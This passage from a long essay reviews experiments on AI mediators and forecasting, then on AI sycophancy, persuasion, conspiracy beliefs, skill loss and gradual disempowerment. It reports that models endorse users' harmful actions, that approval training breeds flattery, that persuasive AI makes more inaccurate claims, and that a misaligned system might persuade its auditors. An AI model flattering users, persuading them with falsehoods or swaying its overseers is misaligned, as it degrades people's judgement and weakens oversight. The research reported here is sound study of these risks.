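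It answers that good coordination also helps the majority defend itself. A coup needs only a few people, who can already meet in a room, so easier coordination might do more to help the millions needed to resist it. But the plotters may be able to afford better AI, and they can act before anyone else knows about the coup.

Some AI tools clearly do more to protect people than to help those who would harm them. A system that screens orders for dangerous DNA does little for a terrorist, and one that traces claims to their sources helps readers more than liars as long as its records are hard to forge. The balance is much less clear for tools that let parties negotiate in secret, because the secrecy that lets two governments discuss their weapons honestly also hides a conspiracy. Developers could keep records that a court can open, but then the governments might not trust the tool with their secrets.

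## Experiments in which AI helped people deliberate and forecast

Researchers have already tested two of the tools in Forethought's programme on people: an AI mediator that helps a group reach agreement, and an AI that predicts events or helps people predict them. Governments managing superhuman AI could use both, since they will need to make deals with rivals and judge how likely various disasters are.

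### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part.

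A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person privately writes a short opinion. The process then has five steps:

1. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 statements, each meant to speak for the whole group.
2. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats these steps to produce several winning statements.
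4. The participants read these statements and rank them themselves.
5. Each person privately criticises the top statement, and the system writes new ones that take the criticisms into account.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, matters because many of the drafts are similar. Suppose three of the five people like a compromise that appears in three nearly identical versions. If everyone voted for one favourite, each version might get one vote and lose to a statement that only two people liked. The Schulze method compares the drafts in pairs, so near-copies do not split the vote.

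The team trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings. This taught both models what people would endorse, but not whether a policy would work.

### Did people agree more?

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups and making one member of each the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

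Criticism improved the statements. Participants chose the revised version over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred the revision just because they had put effort into it, so the researchers ran another trial in which some of the later statements ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher.

The researchers also asked people for their positions before and after the session. They measured agreement as the percentage on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller, so a 4–1 split scores 60 and a 3–2 split scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person switching from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so the gain equals about one such switch for every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

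Agreement did not rise when people only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have helped. The AI may not have been the reason, because views also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The AI's clearer advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds and could, in theory, handle hundreds of people.

The Habermas Machine apparently did not produce agreement by ignoring the minority. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

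Tessler and colleagues then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Over three weekly sessions, every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant link between the shifts in opinion and any slant in the machine's statements, but the estimate leaned in that direction, so a small effect remains possible.

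None of this shows that the groups chose well. Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts, but this one did not, and the machine does not check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the machine as a tool for people who are already informed. Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement, and they recommend using the machine only as part of a larger process.

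### Critics and successors

Some critics think agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that a machine built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. For example, a system that maximises endorsement could learn to write statements too vague to reject. The outside raters judged the machine's statements more informative than human ones, which is some evidence that this had not happened.

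*Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM website, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life. Tessler and colleagues had acknowledged part of this concern, that people who type privately to a machine do not get to know one another.

Defenders reply that a mediator can also make disagreement clearer. Tessler and others write in a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), that a group statement may report that people agree on one point and disagree on another, and that the disagreement then becomes the agenda for a vote or negotiation. In talks about AI, for example, American and Chinese officials could all endorse "test powerful models carefully" and still disagree about who should see the results. A statement that identified this disagreement would give them something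 to negotiate.

An earlier experiment suggests that AI can improve a political conversation without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to word messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though their opinions on policy stayed the same.

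Newer projects try to involve more people. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator saves the mediator's time, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Deliberation could then take much less of people's time, but they may learn little from a discussion they did not have, so a group could reach better decisions without any of its members becoming wiser.

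In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the results and found that the teams shared several assumptions they rarely stated. It suggests that other forms of participation may have to come from outside the technology industry.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting is easier to evaluate than deliberation because events show who was right. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. If p is the probability a forecaster gave and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score over N questions is

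B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and eight of them happen. Each of those eight scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the other two scores 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is 0.16. The average would have been 0.25 if the forecaster had said 50% every time, and 0.20 if the forecaster had said 100%. Being too cautious or too confident therefore worsens the score.

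More generally, if the true chance of an event is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is uncertainty that no forecast can remove. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

### Do people forecast better with an AI assistant?

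In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people six questions about the following weeks, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). The answers were numbers, so the researchers scored the size of each error instead of using the Brier score. Some participants could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo that was told to follow the habits of superforecasters. Others could consult a version that was told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. A control group had a weaker model that would not make forecasts.

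People with the good assistant made errors about 24% smaller than the control group's. People with the bad assistant did just as well, with errors about 28% smaller, although its own predictions were much worse. When asked directly about arrivals by sea, the bad assistant gave a figure 471% too high, while the good assistant's was 20% too high. One question, about the Bitcoin network, strongly affected the comparison. Without it, the good assistant cut people's errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

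The control group had no numerical advice, so part of the gain may have come from having any number to start from on an unfamiliar subject. But the experiment shows that an assistant's own accuracy is a poor predictor of how much it helps people.

Ming (2026) found a similar gap in a small pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Participants predicted the outcomes of questions from the betting site Polymarket, and some worked with one of four AI models. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had used the AI. The table gives the results on the ordinary Brier scale.

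| Who made the forecasts | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| AI models without people | None | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone. The nine who used it to confirm a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The nine who reasoned with it were the only group to do better than the AI.

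People in that last group scored much higher than the other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and seeing things from another person's point of view. These traits resemble wisdom as Johnson and his colleagues describe it. The result suggests that wise people get more from AI, but it doesn't show that AI made them wise. The study also cannot show that their way of working caused their success, because the group had only nine people and Ming sorted them after the fact.

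Ming also tried a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. The share of people who reasoned with the AI rose from 21% to 30%, but those who would otherwise have copied it scored 0.149, no better than people with no AI. Their earlier advantage had apparently come from the AI's answers and would disappear without the tool. Users rated this version about 1 or 2 out of 10, so a company might struggle to sell it.

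*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured how much people rely on advice. Participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then revised their forecast. They moved 65% of the way toward the recommendation when it came from a company's AI system and 55% when it came from a human expert. The revised forecasts were more accurate on average, but people who rely on AI this much will also follow it a long way when it is wrong.

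The way an AI presents its advice can help people decide when to rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people were more accurate at a rating task when they saw the AI's search results and the evidence it had selected, but most other ways of presenting AI assistance did not improve their accuracy. Results were best when the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people who could see its evidence decided the rest.

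If everyone consults the same AI, a group may lose the variety that makes its average forecast accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) warns about this in its review of earlier work, although Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign of it. Groups that include both people and AI systems may avoid the problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment by Abels and Lenaerts in which such mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only AI systems, because the AI systems were individually more accurate but the people's judgements were more varied.

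### Can AI match the best human forecasters?

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary short-term questions. In an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model on its test, ForecastBench, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, it reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

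Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were compared with human forecasts from 2024 rather than current ones. The company sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's current price, which they could just copy as their forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the site did worse than that price and that none clearly beat it. Two forecasters who both score close to the market price may have shown little judgement of their own, so their similar scores on these questions are weak evidence about how they would do where no market exists.

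The forecasting site Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems, and a score of zero means the two did equally well. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer round it scored −0.26, far too close to zero to show that either team was better (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

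On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The win attracted more attention than the team comparisons but is weaker evidence, because luck plays a large part in who wins a tournament with so many entrants. One developer whose company missed the top five had turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with that company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

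### Forecasts about catastrophes

The questions that matter most for extinction differ from those in these contests. A government deciding whether to allow a new AI model needs a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a catastrophe if it approves the model. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

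Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about a decision's effects. If governments delay a model only when it already looks dangerous, catastrophes might be more common after delays than after approvals, even if every delay reduced the danger. To learn what a delay does, a forecaster has to compare outcomes for the same model with and without the delay. The institute is using a strategy game to study how well AI can make such comparisons, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

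According to the same post, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which the post lists among their failures. Forecasters usually start from past rates, and this may work badly when a technology is changing so fast. If so, AI forecasters could be least reliable about the risk from AI, which is the danger people most want to ask them about.

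Accuracy on short-term questions does not settle disputes about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions that could be scored by mid-2025. Yet the AI specialists' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', so at least one group must be badly wrong.

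Rare events also provide little evidence for judging forecasts. Suppose one system puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a 99% chance of happening if the first were right and about a 90% chance if the second were right. Their Brier scores would differ by only about 0.0001 in each of those years, so a government would hardly know which system to trust at the end of the decade.

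### Agreement, calibration and wisdom

Defenders of these tools can argue that agreement and calibration are both parts of wisdom. People need some agreement before they can act together, as Tessler and colleagues argue, and a well-calibrated institution knows how far to trust its own predictions. Some organisations already use AI forecasts. The company Mantic has done work for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But each experiment measured only part of what an institution would need.

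| Test | What it measured | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Endorsement, clarity and agreement | Whether the group was right, and whether the agreement lasted |
| Argyle and colleagues | Quality of conversation and tolerance of opponents | Whether people then decided anything better |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Errors on six short-term forecasts | Whether people improved once the AI was gone |
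| Ming | Accuracy with different ways of using AI | Whether people can learn the successful way |
| ForecastBench and Metaculus | Accuracy of the AI itself | Whether anyone decides better because of it |

*Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. A minister might receive a well-calibrated estimate of a 3% chance of disaster and still not know whether 3% is too much.

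Agreement can make a group's judgement look more reliable than it is. Suppose five advisers independently judge whether an AI model is safe, each has a 60% chance of being right, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. If all five agree, they are right about 88% of the time. If they split 3–2, the majority is right only 60% of the time. If a mediator then gets all five to endorse the majority's answer without giving them any new information, that answer still has a 60% chance of being right, but an official who sees only the unanimous statement may think the chance is close to 88%.

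Deliberation can also reveal facts or arguments that some members missed, in which case the added confidence is justified. The Habermas Machine collects everyone's private opinion before it drafts a statement, so an organiser could publish the original split beside the final statement. An official would know that a unanimous recommendation to release a model had started as a 3–2 split, and could ask what changed the other two advisers' minds.

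## Experiments in which AI flattered, persuaded or replaced human judgement

AI can also make people's judgement worse by flattering them until they stop questioning themselves, talking them into false beliefs, or doing so much of their thinking that they lose the ability to do it. Researchers have tested all three effects, mostly with ordinary people discussing private quarrels or politics. The results matter for extinction risk because anyone deciding whether to release a dangerous AI will probably consult AI first.

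### How researchers measured flattery

Early tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied a broader kind, in which the AI approves of what the user did. For example, if a user writes, "I think I did something wrong," and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters the user even though it disagrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues published a fuller version in *Science* in 2026, with one more experiment.

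They sent 11,587 messages to 11 AI models. Some were general requests for advice. Others came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The rest described deception, lawbreaking or other harm. Another language model then sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated

endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming + disapproving replies).

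When giving general advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' average rate was 48% higher, which apparently means 48 percentage points. The models sided with the writers of the Reddit posts 51% of the time and endorsed 47% of the harmful statements.

This measure ignores replies that took no clear side. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it clearly endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set. Companies have also since replaced the models tested, which were GPT-4o and others from the same period.

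### What flattery did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being someone the Reddit forum had blamed, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what that person had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI, which the researchers had randomly assigned to be either flattering or not. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as commercial systems did.

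Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the flattered group differed from the other group.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
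| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

Some participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

These experiments had no neutral group, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. If flattery raised people's confidence by half a point and criticism lowered it by half a point, the result would look the same as if flattery had raised it by a full point and criticism had had no effect. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been at fault, so some people who refused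 to apologise may have been right to refuse.

The replies themselves are better evidence of worse judgement. The flattering ones were much less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, and Johnson and his colleagues count considering other people's points of view as part of wisdom.

Warning people that a reply came from an AI may do little to reduce its influence. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as strongly. A machine-like tone made no difference either. Participants who thought their adviser was objective were more affected, and people often described the flattering AI as "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view.

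They also rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy having their good opinion of themselves confirmed, especially when they don't have to change anything.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Companies usually train chatbots partly on people's preferences. People compare two replies and pick the better one, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In the usual formula, the chance that someone prefers reply A to reply B is

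P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies.

Training can turn people's slight preference for flattery into a strong habit in a chatbot. Suppose people choose a flattering reply over an equally useful candid one 55% of the time. The flattering reply's reward is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The standard training method multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.2/β), where β measures how firmly the training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot used to flatter half the time and β is 0.05, the odds rise from 1:1 to about 55:1, so it now flatters 98% of the time.

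Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings, so their study does not demonstrate this effect. But Mrinank Sharma, whose resignation letter from Anthropic warned about humanity's wisdom, had led an earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). It found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened its existing protection against flattery.

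### AI against champion debaters

Flattery from an AI leaves people's opinions unchanged, so an AI that can change opinions could do more damage, or more good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text and then rated it again. They were randomly assigned to chat with a person or an AI and were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

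| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

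The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. No individual's estimated effect was clearly larger than the AI's.

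The AI seems to have won by giving people more information. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

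These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

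One conversation therefore seems unlikely to change someone's politics for long. But a brief effect could still mislead someone who must approve or reject an AI model that afternoon. People also talk to AI repeatedly, and nobody knows whether the effects build up. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system might persuade the people auditing it, although they did not test auditors. Knowing more about the issue protected participants only a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among those who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew relatively little.

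The human persuaders were limited to writing to strangers and could not paste in prepared text. A trusted colleague speaking to an official face to face might do much better against an AI.

### When persuasion makes AI less accurate

An AI that persuades people with factual claims could leave them better informed if the claims are true. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), checked 466,769 claims that AI systems made while trying to persuade 76,977 people. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

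The researchers gave the systems one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a system to focus on facts and evidence worked best, changing opinions 27% more than just telling it to be persuasive. But when a version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would change opinions by about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

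Falsehoods did not seem to make the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A model told to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones and start making mistakes. In principle, then, developers could make an AI both persuasive and accurate.

In the 2026 experiments, people who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied, and they felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones. Listeners therefore would not force the system to be accurate, so its accuracy depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs it.

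Many people will be able to build a persuasive AI. In the 2025 study, researchers had a small, freely available model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a reward model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Using personal information about the listener, which many people fear AI will exploit, added less than one point.

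### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that AI persuasion can improve people's beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Psychologists had often argued that conspiracy theories satisfy needs such as a wish for certainty, so facts would rarely change a believer's mind. The researchers suspected that earlier attempts had failed because they used general arguments instead of addressing each believer's own evidence.

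Participants in two experiments described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. They were then randomly assigned to discuss either the theory or an unrelated subject with GPT-4 Turbo, which had been given their written answers. The conversations took three rounds and about eight minutes. On a 100-point scale, belief in the theory fell 16.8 points more among those who discussed it than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. The effect in the first experiment was just as large two months later.

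The data behind these figures, which come from the original paper, had problems. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They reported the problems to Science, which warned its readers while it evaluated a new analysis. The researchers' corrected files, released in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, still show a reduction in belief of about 20%, based on 2,044 believers.

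The main result is probably sound, because other researchers have found it too. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, by a separate European team (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar effect for conspiracy theories about health. The AI's reputation does not seem to explain the effect, since *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) also reports it in people who thought they were talking to a person. A follow-up on antisemitic theories, published by the ADL, an American organisation that opposes antisemitism, attributes most of the effect to the facts in the AI's replies.

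An AI can also supply apparent facts in favour of a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people were not inherently more resistant to an AI that misled them than to one that informed them. Someone in an eight-minute conversation can't check dozens of claims, so a long list sounds convincing whether or not the claims are true.

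Truth still had some advantages. More people changed their minds by a large amount when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, and a later correction reversed the effect of a misleading conversation. After the AI corrected them, participants also wrote more accurate practice posts for social media, while misleading conversations had little effect on their posts. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

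Those safeguards work against an outsider who has to use a company's model, but would do little against the company itself or someone who can remove them from a freely available model.

### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

In Ming's forecasting pilot, some people apparently lost their advantage once the AI stopped giving them answers. Other experiments have tested more directly what happens when people lose access to AI.

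The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, others with an AI tutor that gave hints written by teachers, and others with only their books and notes. The chatbot improved practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the group without AI.

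In a smaller experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among programmers. They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without it. Programmers who asked the AI to explain ideas tended to do better than those who had it write the code, but the programmers chose how to use it, so the method may not have caused the difference.

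In both experiments, people failed to learn something new. Evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weaker. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Three months after it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The doctors may have stopped looking as carefully, but the researchers did not assign the AI at random, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could also explain the drop.

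The most publicised study is one of the weakest. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays, and found weaker connections between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which they switched from writing with ChatGPT to writing without it, or the reverse. Critics pointed to the small sample and noted that lower brain activity during an easier task doesn't show that someone has lost an ability.

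None of these studies measured the judgement needed to govern a superhuman AI. The philosopher Shannon Vallor fears that people will surrender practical wisdom in the same way, but practical wisdom is harder to test than algebra, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment. If it does decline, that would seriously weaken the argument that AI will force people to become wiser, because AI would be removing the practice that teaches them to judge well.

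### Gradual disempowerment

People who hand over more and more decisions to AI might eventually lose their influence as well as their skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe this way even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system tries to seize power.

The argument starts from the fact that institutions need people. Governments need them to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars, and companies need workers and customers, so both have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Being needed also gives people power, because they can strike, resign or refuse an order. If AI did the work, institutions would lose much less by ignoring them. Nobody would have to plan this, because a company that kept its human managers might lose business to a cheaper rival, and a government that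 restrained its companies might fall behind another country.

| Step in the argument | Evidence or conjecture? |
|---|---|
| AI can do the work and make the judgements that institutions now need from people | Evidence for some tasks, such as short-term forecasting and written persuasion; conjecture for the rest |
| Competition pushes institutions to replace people | Likely for some jobs; how far it would go is conjecture |
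| Institutions that need people less will serve them less | Some historical evidence, but scholars dispute it |
| People cannot regain their influence through votes, laws or protest | Conjecture |
| The loss becomes permanent, or leads to extinction | Conjecture |

Countries with a lot of oil offer the closest historical test of the third step, because their governments can fund themselves with oil money instead of taxes. Michael Ross found in 2001 that such countries tend to be less democratic. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it remains one. Strong institutions may therefore survive the change if people build them beforehand, although Norway still needs Norwegians for most other work.

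The last step needs more explanation if it is to end in extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sketches one route, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. But an economy made enormously rich by AI could feed everyone at little cost, so this route also requires the people or machines in control to withhold food. Permanent disempowerment without extinction seems more likely, and the Sienickis would still count it as an existential catastrophe.

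*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology will keep advancing without interruption. Mass unemployment might interrupt it. People who lost their jobs could still vote, and a general strike could hurt institutions as long as they needed the remaining workers. So people would have the best chance of stopping the process early on.

They would also have the least reason to be alarmed then. The Hugging Face break-in gave companies and governments an event to react to, but a slow loss of influence might never produce one. The loss would be even harder to notice if AI systems reassured people that things were going well, or argued persuasively against every proposed limit. No experiment has tested whether flattery and persuasion would have this effect on a whole society.

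### Are flattery and dependence design choices?

Developers can already change much of the behaviour in these experiments. Cheng and colleagues made one version of their AI flatter people and another challenge them. Bastani and colleagues avoided the harm to students by having their AI tutor give hints instead of answers. A single instruction to be accurate made an AI much less useful for spreading conspiracy theories.

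When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on its own test. Anthropic's automated researchers also made some progress against sycophancy. Neither result shows that users now make better decisions. A model can stop praising people openly and still leave out the other side of a dispute, and a company's own test may miss that.

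Customers may also resist the better designs. Cheng's participants preferred the AI that flattered them, and Ming's users disliked the AI that asked questions. A company that makes its chatbot more candid could lose customers to a competitor that does not. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will solve this and suggest that regulators require sycophancy tests before a model is released.

Such tests could cover the large companies whose chatbots most people use. They could also measure effects on users, as Cheng and colleagues did, such as whether people become more certain they are right or less willing to apologise. A company then couldn't pass just by removing compliments from its chatbot's replies.

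## Whether AI is a mirror of human thought, and how the answer changes risk estimates

To judge whether an AI system much more powerful than a chatbot might kill everyone, people have to guess how it would behave in situations that no test has covered. They often do this by comparing AI to a mirror or an alien. In the mirror framing, AI systems reflect human thought and culture and have no mind or aims of their own. In the alien framing, they imitate human speech but work by processes, and perhaps towards goals, unlike ours.

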